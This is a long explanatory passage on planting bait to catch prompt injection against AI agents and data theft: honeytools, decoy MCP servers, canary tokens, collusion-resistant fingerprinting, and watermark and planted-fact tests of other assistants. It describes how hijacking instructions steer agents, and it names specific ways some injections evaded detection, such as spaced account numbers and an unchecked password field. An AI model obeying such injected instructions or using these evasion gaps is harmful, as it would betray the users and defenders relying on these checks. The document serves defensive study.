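The 48 remaining prompts imitated attackers with increasing knowledge. Some knew only that a defence existed, others knew the names of the fake tools, and the best informed knew how all three checks worked. Rassul and Rashid ran each prompt in three languages, three times, on all four models, for a planned total of 1,728 runs. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 attacks succeeded and AgentShield detected all of them, which is still compatible with a miss rate of about 8%. On GPT-5-mini, no attacks succeeded, so those runs provide no evidence about evasion.

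Seven attacks on the open models escaped detection. Llama 3.3 sometimes put spaces in bank account numbers, which defeated a check that compared them character by character. DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials into a password-change field that the allowlist did not cover. Both gaps are easy to close, but they are in the allowlist, which had raised most of the alarms.

Some prompts warned the agent that a fake tool was a trap and told it not to use it. Agents called fake tools 87 times across all informed attacks, and Rassul and Rashid conclude that such warnings do not reliably work. That total is a poor measure of whether warnings work, because it includes prompts with no warning. One of their sample prompts for a poorly informed attacker tells the agent to run `export_all_user_data` by name. GPT-5-mini made 52 of the 87 calls, although Rassul and Rashid write that it refused every attack.

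The researchers who tested AgentShield wrote all these attacks by hand. They cite tests by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to each defence beat 12 other systems, with success rates above 90%. An automated attack that learned from every alarm would be a harder test for AgentShield than any in their experiments.

### AgentShield on a newer model

The four models were old or small by late 2026. This is less of a limitation because agent builders increasingly give routine tool work to smaller, cheaper models, as *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out. The one test on a newer model is in *APEX* (2026), where researchers from Tsinghua University and eight other institutions compared AgentShield and 12 other defences with their own on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

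AgentShield reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 17.0% with no defence to 0.48%. On part of Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, it reduced the share only from 59.8% to 42.5%. That benchmark adds the attacker's own tools to the agent's list, and an agent that obeys the hidden text probably calls one of those instead of a honeytool.

The agent also completed fewer harmless AgentDojo tasks with AgentShield running, 83.5% instead of 88.7%, or about five fewer out of 97. False alarms may have stopped some of those five. The drop could equally be chance, since the agent completed six more tasks than usual with spotlighting, which cannot block tool calls.

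*APEX* also uses bait, and its tests, unlike Rassul and Rashid's, separate the bait from the ordinary rules. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, software lists the actions the user's request permits and the permitted sources for each value. It then plants unique fake values in the material the agent will read, for example in place of an account number, where only a hijacked agent would pass them on. If a fake number appears in a proposed payment, the agent must have taken it from text it should not have acted on, so the software stops the payment.

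When the researchers removed the permission check but kept the planted values, 57.6% of the Agent Security Bench attacks succeeded, hardly fewer than with no defence. The planted values worked much better on two other benchmarks, cutting the success rate from 36.2% to 4.2% for attacks hidden mainly in tool descriptions, and from 28.9% to 2.2% for attacks hidden in skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can reuse. They probably did worse on Agent Security Bench because its attacks call tools the user never authorised. A permission check can reject such a call, but the call may contain no planted value.

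So bait can stop many attacks without an allowlist, but how many depends heavily on the attack. These figures count thefts prevented, not alarms raised. Replacing the attacker's account number with a fake one can prevent a theft even if the fake number never reaches a tool call.

### Perfect precision by definition

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, makes a stronger claim for the fake tools in his open-source package, prompt-shield. The package has five default names, including `admin_shell` and `internal_debug_console`, and treats any call to one of them as a confirmed injection "with one hundred percent precision". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

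precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms).

Munirathinam reasons that no harmless request leads an agent to call the fake tools. If this is assumed, every call counts as an attack, so there are no false alarms and precision is 100% whatever the agent does. His 20 software tests confirm that the detector recognises a fake tool's name in the formats that common agent frameworks use, but they do not measure how often an agent that has not been hijacked calls one. He left the detector out of his benchmark comparison because it needs recorded tool calls and the benchmarks contain only text.

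The fake tools' names make it doubtful that only a hijacked agent would call them. An agent told to restart a stuck program might reasonably try a tool called `admin_shell`. The detector has a second mode, which raises an alarm when text merely mentions a fake tool. An email between engineers about the new decoys would set it off, even if no agent had called one.

One experiment suggests that agents make such calls even when they haven't been hijacked. Zenity Labs' *Enabling Safety in AI Agents via Choice Architecture* describes a tool, meant as an exit rather than bait, that a model could call if it thought a request was unsafe. Models called it in about 20% of harmless tests when several other tools were available, but never in a simpler setup with no other tools. Bait whose name discourages use should cause fewer false alarms, as AgentShield's did, but a legitimate agent has also triggered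 real bait. If attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate well under 1% can produce more false alarms than true ones.

### A decoy server for an intruder on the machine

A fake tool can also catch someone who has broken into a developer's computer. The developer's agent keeps a configuration file that lists the MCP servers it can connect to, and an intruder may read the file to see what else they can reach. In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser adds an entry called "vault" to this file, which points to a small program that poses as an MCP server. The program offers two tools, one for reading secrets and one for querying the company's main database.

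The program sends an alert when anyone connects, asks for the list of tools or calls one. A request for the list shows only that someone is looking around, but a call reveals more about what the intruder wants because the alert includes the values supplied, such as a database query for administrators' email addresses.

The developer's own agent reads the same file, and by default it will connect to the decoy at the start of every session and set off the alarm. Zeltser therefore disables the entry in the agent's settings. The agent then ignores the server, so the decoy will normally miss a prompt injection that works through the agent's listed tools. It catches an intruder, or an intruder's software, that finds the entry and connects to the server independently.

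Zeltser recommends names that sound like real internal services, such as `secrets_vault_read`, which is the reverse of Rassul and Rashid's advice. He can make the names as tempting as he likes because an agent that hasn't been hijacked never sees the disabled tools. AgentShield's honeytools are visible to the agent during every task, so a tempting name there would cause false alarms.

When an intruder asks the fake vault for a secret, the vault returns an invented cloud key. Zeltser suggests returning a live token instead, such as one of Thinkst's monitored keys. The company then gets a second alert if somebody tries the key, even weeks later and on another machine.

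## Fingerprinted records that show which copy leaked

If someone tries a planted cloud key from an unknown machine, the company learns that the key has leaked. But if it planted the same key in five places, it can't tell which one the intruder found. Using a different key in each place solves this. Intelligence services have long used the same method on people, giving each suspect a slightly different version of a secret document and waiting to see which version gets out. Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, described it as standard practice in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987), and Tom Clancy named it the canary trap in his novel *Patriot Games* the same year. Clancy's hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a report and gives each of 96 numbered copies a different combination. He makes the paragraphs lurid so that a reporter will want to quote them word for word.

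### How many copies a few details can distinguish

The company can do the same with its invented customers. Suppose one of them, Margaret Hollis, lives at either number 14 or number 41 and placed her last order on either 3 May or 5 May. Those two details give four versions of her record, and every further two-way detail doubles the number. With *b* details that the company can set independently, it can distinguish

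2^*b* copies,

so ten details are enough for 1,024 copies.

Ten details with two possible values each can identify one of 1,024 copies only if all ten resurface. If a thief publishes only seven, they match eight copies. Including more details in each copy reduces this ambiguity. If the company sets every detail at random, a copy that didn't leak matches all *r* recovered details with probability 1/2^*r*, so the expected number of accidental matches among *n* copies is (*n* − 1)/2^*r*. For 1,024 copies and 20 recovered details, that is about 0.001.

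The differences between copies should go in the decoy records, because a wrong house number for a real customer could mean a lost parcel. They should also be details that a thief has a reason to keep. Someone tidying a stolen list may change "St" to "Street", but won't alter Margaret Hollis's email address if they want to write to her. An email address can also take far more than two values, so using a different one in each copy can replace all ten details, as long as the thief keeps that column.

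### Versions for accounts, conversations and suppliers

An assistant's software can vary a decoy even though the assistant doesn't hand out files. The document store needs only one record for Margaret Hollis, and the software can fill in her email address just before adding the record to the prompt. The address can depend on the logged-in customer, the conversation or session, the version of the search index, or the outside company that runs the model.

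| The decoy differs for each | What a resurfaced decoy shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Which login received the record | Whether the customer or someone with the customer's password took it |
| Session | Which conversation contained it | Who was typing, or whether hidden text in an email made the request |
| Index version | Which month's index it came from | When the theft happened, since backups keep old indexes available |
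| Outside model provider | Which provider's traffic contained it | Which company or employee along the way kept it |

An assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day could give each one its own version of the decoy records for a year by varying only 22 details, each with two possible values. But a thief who asked about Margaret Hollis in two conversations would see her address change, which a real customer's address rarely does. Giving each login one permanent version is safer. On a public website with no logins, the company may have to settle for changing the decoys whenever it rebuilds the index, which identifies the stolen version but not the visitor who took it.

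### Bait in data sent to a hosted model

Many companies send their prompts to a model on someone else's servers. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, advises them to include unique strings with no business value in those prompts, and then look for the strings in the model's answers, in outside logs and on internet forums. It also recommends searching for cryptographic hashes of the data, which it calls fingerprinting. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have identical hashes. Hashes can help a company recognise its own file, but they distinguish copies only if the copies already differ. If someone changes even one character in a copy, its hash no longer matches the original.

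Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, used bait to test routers, which forward an agent's requests to several model providers and can read everything that passes through. The researchers sent fake AWS keys through 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Seventeen routers used a key, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. All 17 were free, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, adds that the study counted a router only if a key sent through it later produced activity at AWS.

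Finding no key misuse among the 28 paid routers doesn't show that paid routers handle secrets more safely. If they misused keys at the same rate as the free ones, about 4%, a sample of 28 would still include no misuse about 30% of the time.

The use of a leaked key does not always reveal who took it. A developer may buy access from a reseller, who buys it from a wholesaler, who uses a third router to reach the model, and the developer sees only the reseller. If a key sent through this chain is later used, the developer learns only that someone in the chain took it. Liu, Shou and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and, Crosley reports, could not always tell whether a router's operator, someone further along a chain or an unrelated person had used it.

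### A copy is not a person

A recent case in Canada shows how a fingerprint can help trace a leak to one copy. Elections Alberta, which runs the province's elections, gives political parties copies of its list of 2.9 million voters. Each copy contains its own fictitious names, according to court reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*. On 30 April 2026, the agency announced in *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* that a group called the Centurion Project had used the Republican Party of Alberta's copy.

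The agency still needed a court order to find out who had the data. The order gave both organisations four days to name everyone to whom they had given the list or access to it, according to Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026). A fictitious voter can identify which party's copy leaked, but not who passed it on or why. Elections Alberta now also checks petitions for the fictitious names, since a fictitious voter's signature would suggest that someone had copied names from the leaked list.

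A version also stops identifying its recipient once other people have it. In 2008 Tesla reportedly sent each employee a slightly different email to find out who was talking to the press. The company's top lawyer forwarded his own version to the staff, so anyone could then leak that version without being identified.

The defender could also be the source of a leak. *AuditShare* (2019) points out that whoever distributes the copies knows what is in each one and could leak a recipient's version to frame that recipient. A guilty recipient can therefore claim to have been framed, or deny having received the data. If the company may need to convince a court, it should have a record that neither side can alter later, showing which version it sent to whom. This record still doesn't rule out a leak from the company's own archive.

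### Two thieves who compare copies

Suppose the company gives each of two contractors a list of 10,000 customer records, including 50 decoys that appear in no other copy. If the contractors compare lists, they will find 9,950 records in common and 50 in each list that the other lacks. They can delete the unshared records and sell the rest, which contain no decoys. If both lists contain the same decoys with different details, the comparison exposes those too.

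Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, showed how to design fingerprints that survive such a comparison. Their method treats a fingerprint as a row of positions, each holding a 0 or a 1. Their marking assumption is that thieves can alter only the positions where their copies differ, because they cannot find the others. If *c* thieves hold copies *x*¹ to *x*ᶜ and release a copy *y*, then for every position *i*

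if *x*¹ᵢ = *x*²ᵢ = … = *x*ᶜᵢ, then *y*ᵢ has that same value.

*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives an example of Boneh and Shaw's code with four recipients and three blocks of three positions. The names used here are not from the paper.

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Bea | 000 | 111 | 111 |
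| Cal | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| Dev | 000 | 000 | 000 |

If Bea and Cal compare copies, they find differences only in block 2, so their released copy must still have 000 in block 1 and 111 in block 3. If they fill block 2 mostly with ones, it will differ from block 1, and Bea's is the only copy in which those two blocks differ. If they fill it mostly with zeros, it will differ from block 3, which points to Cal. To protect innocent recipients as well, the company must use blocks much longer than three positions and secretly shuffle the positions so that thieves can't tell which block each one belongs to.

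Those long blocks are the main drawback. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), the length of Boneh and Shaw's code grows with *c*⁴, where *c* is the number of thieves, so doubling the number of thieves makes the code 16 times longer. Tardos reduced this growth to *c*² in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003) and proved that no code could improve on this by more than a constant factor.

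Tardos's code relies on chance. For each position the company picks a secret probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. When a copy leaks, the company looks at the positions where it has a 1 and calculates a score for every recipient. A recipient whose copy also has a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*), and one whose copy has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.1, a match adds 3 and a mismatch subtracts a third, so sharing a rare 1 with the leaked copy counts heavily. An innocent recipient's score averages zero, and the company accuses anyone whose score passes a set limit. The number of positions needed is

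*m* = 100*c*² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉,

where ε is the chance of accusing one particular innocent recipient and the brackets mean rounding up. For two thieves and an error of one in a million, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and 100 × 4 × 14 gives 5,600 positions.

This figure is only a guide. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues note in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that Tardos's proof covers groups of seven or more. They also found that a code about a fifth as long may be enough in typical use. *The Blob* (2020) quotes a later estimate of the code length, (π²/2)*c*² ln(*U*/*P*), where *U* is the number of recipients and *P* is the chance of accusing any innocent one. For two thieves among 100 recipients, with a chance of one in 10,000, that comes to about 270 positions.

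A two-hour film can hold a code of about 840 positions, based on the capacity of about seven positions per minute of video that Škorić and colleagues cite. To hold a 5,600-position code, fifty decoy records would each need 112 details with two possible values, but a 270-position code would need only five or six per record.

Customer records also violate the marking assumption. Thieves who find that Margaret Hollis's house number differs between their copies can delete her whole record, including the details that match. With six details in each decoy, most decoys would differ in at least one detail between any two copies, and the thieves could delete all of those decoys.

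### Decoys shared by pairs

It may be more practical to vary which decoys each copy contains than to vary their details. Suppose the company has ten contractors. For every pair of contractors, it invents one customer and puts that record only in their two copies. There are 45 pairs, so it needs 45 decoys, and each copy contains nine. If two contractors compare lists and delete every record that only one of them holds, they will keep the decoy they share, because it looks like a real customer. If that decoy turns up for sale, the company has reason to suspect both.

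If a contractor acting alone leaks a whole list, the leak contains nine decoys that appear together only in that contractor's copy. Small leaks are harder to trace because a single decoy could have come from either or both of the two contractors who share it. Each copy should therefore also contain a few decoys that appear in no other copy.

Two thieves who publish only part of their combined data may accidentally cast suspicion on an innocent contractor, by dropping the decoy they share and keeping one that the first thief shares with that contractor. Giving each pair of contractors several decoys makes this less likely. If the thieves publish a random half of the records they have in common, a single shared decoy survives half the time, but at least one of three survives about 87% of the time.

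Larger groups soon require many more decoys. Three contractors who keep only the records that all of them hold will delete every decoy shared by just two of them. Covering every group of three among ten contractors would take another 120 decoys. *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* (2003) describes a way to overlap marks so that their number grows only with the square root of the number of recipients. But the method was designed for signals hidden in media such as images, and it may not work as well for customer records, which a thief can delete whole.

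### How planted data resurfaces

These fingerprints help only once someone notices the leaked data. A live token gives the quickest notice because it reports the time of use and a network address, although a thief can hide the real address behind a virtual private network. An invented customer's mailbox gives no notice until somebody writes to it. If a stolen list appears in a public dump, the company can search it for the decoys' names, but someone has to find the dump first. Planted facts may also turn up in another AI system's answers, but confirming this takes separate tests.

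Live tokens can also trace a theft to its starting point, as they did at the software company Grafana. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an attack on 26 April 2025 through a faulty automated workflow on GitHub, where the company stores its code. Grafana had hidden fake AWS keys among its real ones. A key shared across the whole organisation would show that someone had broken into one of its code repositories, and a key planted in a single repository would show which one.

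Grafana Labs set a canary trap by putting a different decoy token in each repository. An attacker copied keys and ran TruffleHog, a program that tests whether stolen keys work. The test set off an alarm because Grafana had paid for tokens that TruffleHog could not recognise as decoys without trying them. Grafana Labs credits the placement of the tokens with revealing the exact entry point.

Grafana says it contained the intrusion within minutes, but its investigation lasted until 12 May, and the attacker gained access to secrets in five public repositories. The company found no changes to its code and no exposure of customer data. It believes detection would have taken longer without the tokens, which is plausible, but it had no comparable attack without them.

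To keep such alarms traceable, Grafana Labs recommends planting one token per location, with a note recording its owner and where it is. After an alarm, staff should keep the used token as evidence, because the thief may reuse or sell it, and plant a new one in its place. Grafana has planted tens of thousands of tokens, and a few employees set some off while looking around before the company had announced them.

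Finding one entry point doesn't secure the others. In a separate attack in May 2026, intruders downloaded Grafana's source code with a genuine workflow credential that the company had failed to replace, as The Hacker News' *Grafana GitHub Breach Exposes Source Code via TanStack npm Attack* (2026) reports.

An experiment in August and September 2026 showed most clearly how quickly a live token can reveal a theft. The pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr and a colleague had put fake AWS keys from Tracebit in configuration files on decoy servers they run. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys. Ten seconds after the server had issued them, the same machine made 19 requests for one of the cheapest models available on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out language models. AWS refused them all because a rule attached to the keys denied every such request.

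The summary of *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) says that thieves stole 53 sets of keys and tried them all on Bedrock within ten seconds of each theft. The body of the article counts 52 sets and gives the ten-second delay for only two occasions, the one in Tokyo and a single request from Brussels on 3 September. These two cases show that a thief can test a key almost at once, but not how quickly thieves tried the rest.

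The keys also linked thefts to later use when network addresses could not. In another campaign that set off the same tokens, the machines that used the keys had different addresses from the ones that stole them, so a company that compared only addresses would have seen two unrelated visitors. The keys still did not identify who was responsible, and hrbrmstr could not tell whether the six machines behind the Bedrock thefts belonged to one person or to several people with the same software.

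### Data that nobody uses

A thief who keeps the stolen data private and never acts on the bait triggers no alert. For example, a competitor can read the company's discount rules, lower its own prices and delete the file. It can also write only to customers it already knows are real, so the invented mailboxes receive nothing.

The same limit applies to outside providers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 services that resell access to models. The researchers compared the services' answers and bills with those of the official providers and checked whether the services obeyed restrictions on tools. They point out that a service can store every conversation and still return correct answers, so their tests cannot detect storage. Bait can reveal it, but only if someone uses or publishes what the service has stored. The 17 routers that used fake keys are therefore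 a minimum count of those that kept them, since others may have kept the keys without trying them.

Silence is weak evidence of honesty for the same reason. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider secretly keeps its data, and that a provider that did so would touch the bait within a year one time in five. If a year passes with no alarm, the chance that the provider is keeping the data is

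(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%, hardly lower than before.

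## Detecting planted data in another AI system's answers

A competitor that has stolen the company's customer list may load it into its own AI assistant. Anyone with access to that assistant can then ask it about Margaret Hollis, the planted customer, so the company doesn't have to wait for the competitor to write to her.

Tests for stolen text in the assistant's answers are much more reliable when the competitor has put the text in a document store than when it has trained a model on it. With a document store, the exact wording is in the model's context when it answers, and a few well-chosen questions can bring some of it out. With training, the model retains only what it learned from the text, and a passage that appeared once among billions may leave no measurable trace.

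### A secret bias in the choice of words

A company can search its own assistant's output for canary strings, but a competitor's assistant will usually paraphrase and leave them out. *WARD* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) hides the mark in word choice instead. Before releasing its documents, the owner has a language model reword them. For each token, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary into a green set and a red set, and the software makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The text reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce. When another assistant retrieves the text and uses it in an answer, part of that surplus carries over.

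The owner asks the suspect assistant a question about each document, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, and unmarked text would have a share *γ* of green tokens, the test score is

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text. Suppose the answers contain 1,000 tokens, of which 500 would be green by chance, and the owner counts 560. The surplus is 60 and the standard deviation is about 15.8, so *z* is 3.8. An assistant that had never seen the documents would score that high about once in 13,500 tests. Jovanović and colleagues require a score of 4, which occurs by chance about once in 32,000 tests, so this result falls just short. The owner can ask more questions to collect more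 tokens. If 56% are still green after 2,000 tokens, *z* rises to 5.4.

The score grows with the amount of text, so a small rise in the share of green tokens can pass the test. Across 100 answers of 400 tokens each, a rise of one percentage point is enough.

The count is valid only if the owner counts each repeated phrase once, since repeats are not new evidence, and writes the questions from the original documents. When Jovanović and colleagues based questions on the watermarked versions, green words passed from the questions into the answers, and many more assistants were wrongly flagged.

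Ward was tested on a collection that imitates news coverage, with four articles by different language models about each invented event, so an assistant could know the facts in the owner's article from another article. A simpler test, which asks questions that supposedly only the owner's document can answer, failed for this reason. In one set of trials, it wrongly flagged every assistant that didn't have the owner's documents. Ward was correct in every trial, on three models, and needed at most 80 questions. It still worked when the assistant was told not to copy its sources, and when software blocked any run of ten tokens that matched a source.

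Ward raised no false alarm in 60 trials on assistants that lacked the documents. Sixty trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%, so the figure of one in 32,000 comes from the statistics, not the experiment. The watermark did not make the assistant's answers worse. Their quality ratings averaged 0.9475 with marked documents and 0.9465 without.

### Adding documents instead of rewording them

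Rewording suits news articles better than customer records or poems. In *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant's score for interpreting a set of Chinese poems fell from 0.908 to 0.719 after the poems were reworded with Ward. Their method leaves the original documents unchanged and adds a few invented ones that carry the watermark.

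To make an invented document, a language model records the topic, style and length of a real one. It then makes up people or things that fit the topic and describes how they are related. A second model, with the green-word bias switched on, turns these notes into an article. The owner keeps a question that only this article can answer. Because no other document mentions the invented names, the question nearly always retrieves the right one. In a test with 500 invented documents, hidden with a medical collection among about 8 million web pages, the search software found the right document every time.

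The new method detected every theft with 12 invented documents and 12 questions, with the cut-off set to accuse 1% of innocent assistants. At the same cut-off and with the same number of questions, Ward detected 79.2%. With a single question, the new method detected only 29.4% of thefts, because one answer contains too few tokens. The owner can also plant fewer documents and ask more questions about each. The new method detected every theft with five documents and 14 questions about each, and 96.6% with one document and 14 questions.

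The invented documents outperformed Ward by a much wider margin on technical questions about mathematical software, where the need for exact wording leaves a model little freedom to substitute words. With ten questions, the invented documents caught all thefts, while Ward caught 4.9%.

### Facts about things that do not exist

Both methods depend on the wording staying intact. If a thief has a model paraphrase each passage before the assistant reads it, the paraphrase will replace many of the green words but keep the facts. *SENTINELRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore plants invented facts, such as one about a nonexistent drug called Xylophine-9. The owner generates a pool of 500 such facts, uses a secret key to choose 50, and has a model write each one as a passage in the style of the collection. A different key selects a different 50, so the facts can also identify separate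 copies.

To test a suspect assistant, the owner asks what Xylophine-9 is for, and another language model judges whether the answer agrees with the planted fact. An innocent assistant will usually reply that it doesn't know, but it may guess correctly. Kwok and colleagues put 200 questions to each of several innocent assistants and found that at most 1% of the answers agreed with the planted facts. To be cautious, they assume a rate of 2%. At that rate, an innocent assistant would give at least two planted answers out of four about 0.2% of the time, so requiring two matches keeps the chance of wrongly flagging it below their 1% cut-off. With four questions, the method detected more than 99% of thefts on all four models tested.

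The table compares the three methods in their own developers' tests.

| Method | What the owner plants | Questions | Thefts detected | Cut-off for false alarms | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward (Jovanović and colleagues) | A watermark in every document | Up to 80 | 100% | About 0.003% | Same quality rating |
| Watermarked documents (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) | 12 invented documents | 12 | 100% | 1% | Same scores on two tasks |
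| SentinelRAG (Kwok and colleagues) | 50 invented facts | 4 | Over 99% | 1% | Up to 1% changed in six collections |

The question counts exaggerate the differences, because Ward's cut-off is about 300 times stricter. A company would need something close to Ward's standard to accuse a competitor publicly. SentinelRAG can reach that standard with three matches in four questions. An assistant without the planted data would produce that result about three times in 100,000, if the 2% assumption is right and the questions are independent.

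Paraphrasing separated the methods more clearly. In tests by Kwok and colleagues on a medical collection, it cut Ward's score from 3.40 to −0.44 and the watermarked documents' score from 2.84 to 0.81, and both of the lower scores look like chance. The assistant still gave back 45 of the 50 planted facts, down from 47. On a collection of web pages, the number fell from 39 to 26, but five would have been enough for detection. Ward is a rival to Kwok and colleagues' own method, and it scored below its own cut-off even before paraphrasing, so its developers might have got better results. Still, a bias in word choice seems unlikely to survive when most of the words are replaced.

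Planted facts need to be about invented things. An earlier method, RAG-WM, falsely linked real things, for example by claiming that aspirin treats diabetes. Kwok and colleagues found that assistants without the planted data still gave RAG-WM's planted answers up to 29% of the time, because real subjects already appear together in real documents. Ordinary users who ask about aspirin could also receive the false claim. Their questions seldom retrieve a passage about an invented subject such as Xylophine-9, unless the collection is small. When 50 passages were planted among 1,000 documents, about 10% of ordinary questions retrieved a different set of documents.

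The company can use the planted facts already in its decoy records in the same way. It should ask the competitor's assistant for a detail that is hard to guess. Margaret Hollis's email address is a much better test than whether she lives at number 14 or number 41, because an assistant that knows the two choices will guess the house number correctly half the time.

### Reddit's hidden post and Cloudflare's hidden sites

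If the planted text is unguessable, one match may be enough to detect it without statistics. Reddit relied on such a match in a lawsuit it filed in October 2025 against the AI search company Perplexity, the data-collection company SerpApi and two other firms. Reddit alleges that the four companies evaded its restrictions by taking its users' posts from Google's search results. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) compares its evidence to the marked banknotes used to catch a bank robber. It describes a test post that "could only be crawled by Google's search engine" (quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Copyrighted Posts*) and alleges that Perplexity's service was giving out the contents within hours.

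If the post was unavailable elsewhere, its contents must have passed through Google. The test does not show who took them from there, and the complaint attributes this to Perplexity "and/or its co-defendants". Training and releasing a model takes far longer than a few hours, so it is very unlikely that Perplexity had trained one on the post. A search service that looks up pages and summarises them could easily have reproduced the contents in that time.

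Perplexity describes its service in much the same way. It has replied that it "does not train AI models on content" (PPC Land, *perplexity denies training ai models as cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*) and that it summarises Reddit discussions and cites them (Search Engine Journal). Neither reply contradicts the test. SerpApi (2026) argues that it read only Google's public results pages and that Reddit has no copyright in what its users write.

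On 31 July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the suit (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). Reddit can pursue its claims under the American law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work (Asianet Newsable, *RDDT Stock Set For Worst Day On Record*). The judge also let a conspiracy claim proceed but dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition (Punto Informatico, *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*). Perplexity responded that Reddit was trying to control public web pages it does not own. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true, so no court has yet examined whether the test post worked as Reddit claims.

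Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, had published a similar test of Perplexity in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine listed, each with a file barring all automated visitors, and then asked Perplexity about them. Cloudflare reported that the answers described the sites' contents. Perplexity dismissed the report as a sales pitch and denied that the software Cloudflare had identified was its own. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from collecting pages in bulk.

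Cloudflare's test supports a narrower conclusion than Reddit's. Its questions named the sites, so Perplexity's software could have visited them after receiving the questions. If Cloudflare's account is right, something ignored the instruction to stay away, but the answers don't show that Perplexity had collected or stored the pages beforehand. Testing an assistant with bait on a public website has the same problem. Bait that exists only in private records avoids it, because the assistant has no public page to fetch.

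### One planted item among 999 twins

Detecting that a model was trained on planted data is harder, because a model may be unable to reproduce a text it was trained on. But the owner can use researchers' method for measuring memorisation, which compares the probability the model assigns to a planted sequence with the probabilities it assigns to similar sequences it was not trained on.

The rank test turns this comparison into a measure of evidence. Before releasing its data, the owner generates 1,000 items by the same random procedure, for example 1,000 invented order numbers in the same format. It picks one at random to plant and keeps the other 999 private. Later it measures the probability that the suspect model gives to each of the 1,000 and ranks them. If the model never saw the planted item, that item is no different from its twins and is equally likely to take any rank. The chance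 of its coming first is therefore one in 1,000. In general,

*p* = (1 + *b*) / 1,000,

where *b* is the number of unplanted twins to which the model gives at least as high a probability. If *b* is 0, *p* = 0.001, and if nine twins do as well as the planted item, *p* = 0.01.

The test requires no assumptions about how the model works, but it fails unless the owner chooses the planted item at random. If the owner picks the most natural-looking order number, even a model that never trained on it may rank it above its twins. The twins must also stay private, because a model that has trained on some of them will rank those higher too.

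A *p* of 0.001 is weaker evidence if the owner has tested many models. Among 50 models that were not trained on the planted item, there is about a 5% chance that at least one ranks it first. The owner can get stronger evidence by planting several items. If a model was not trained on either of two independent items, the chance that both rank first among their own 999 twins is one in a million.

The main practical obstacle is that the test requires the probability that the model assigns to a text the owner chooses, and commercial services often do not disclose it. Anyone can measure this probability on a model whose weights are public.

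### A thousand copies for a weak signal

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, developed this kind of test with random character sequences. They also looked for long random codes that already happened to be in the training text of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times.

Smaller models memorise less. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented sequences into books used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch. Medium-length sequences were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. Only the longest sequences, at 100 tokens, became detectable, and only when repeated 1,000 times.

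Even then the signal was weak. The reported AUC was 0.75, meaning that a planted sequence scored as more familiar than a random unplanted one three times out of four. In a rank test with 999 twins, about 250 of them would on average beat the planted sequence, so one trap would not be enough evidence. An owner would need roughly 13 independent traps, each repeated 1,000 times, for a 50% chance of reaching *p* = 0.001. This may be practical for a publisher with a large catalogue, but probably not for a company with 10,000 customer records, which would have to put each trap in a tenth of them.

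The model in the experiment was tiny by today's standards, so the result is no longer much of a guide to how much models memorise. The need for repetition is a more serious limitation, because developers routinely remove duplicate passages before training, and 1,000 identical copies are what deduplication software is designed to find.

In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye addressed this problem with fuzzy duplicates, copies that differ in a few tokens. They further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on such copies, and it memorized them nearly as well as exact ones. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. The model evidently combines what the copies have in common, so the owner can spread out the changes so that no two copies share a long identical passage. Software that removes only exact duplicates would miss them.

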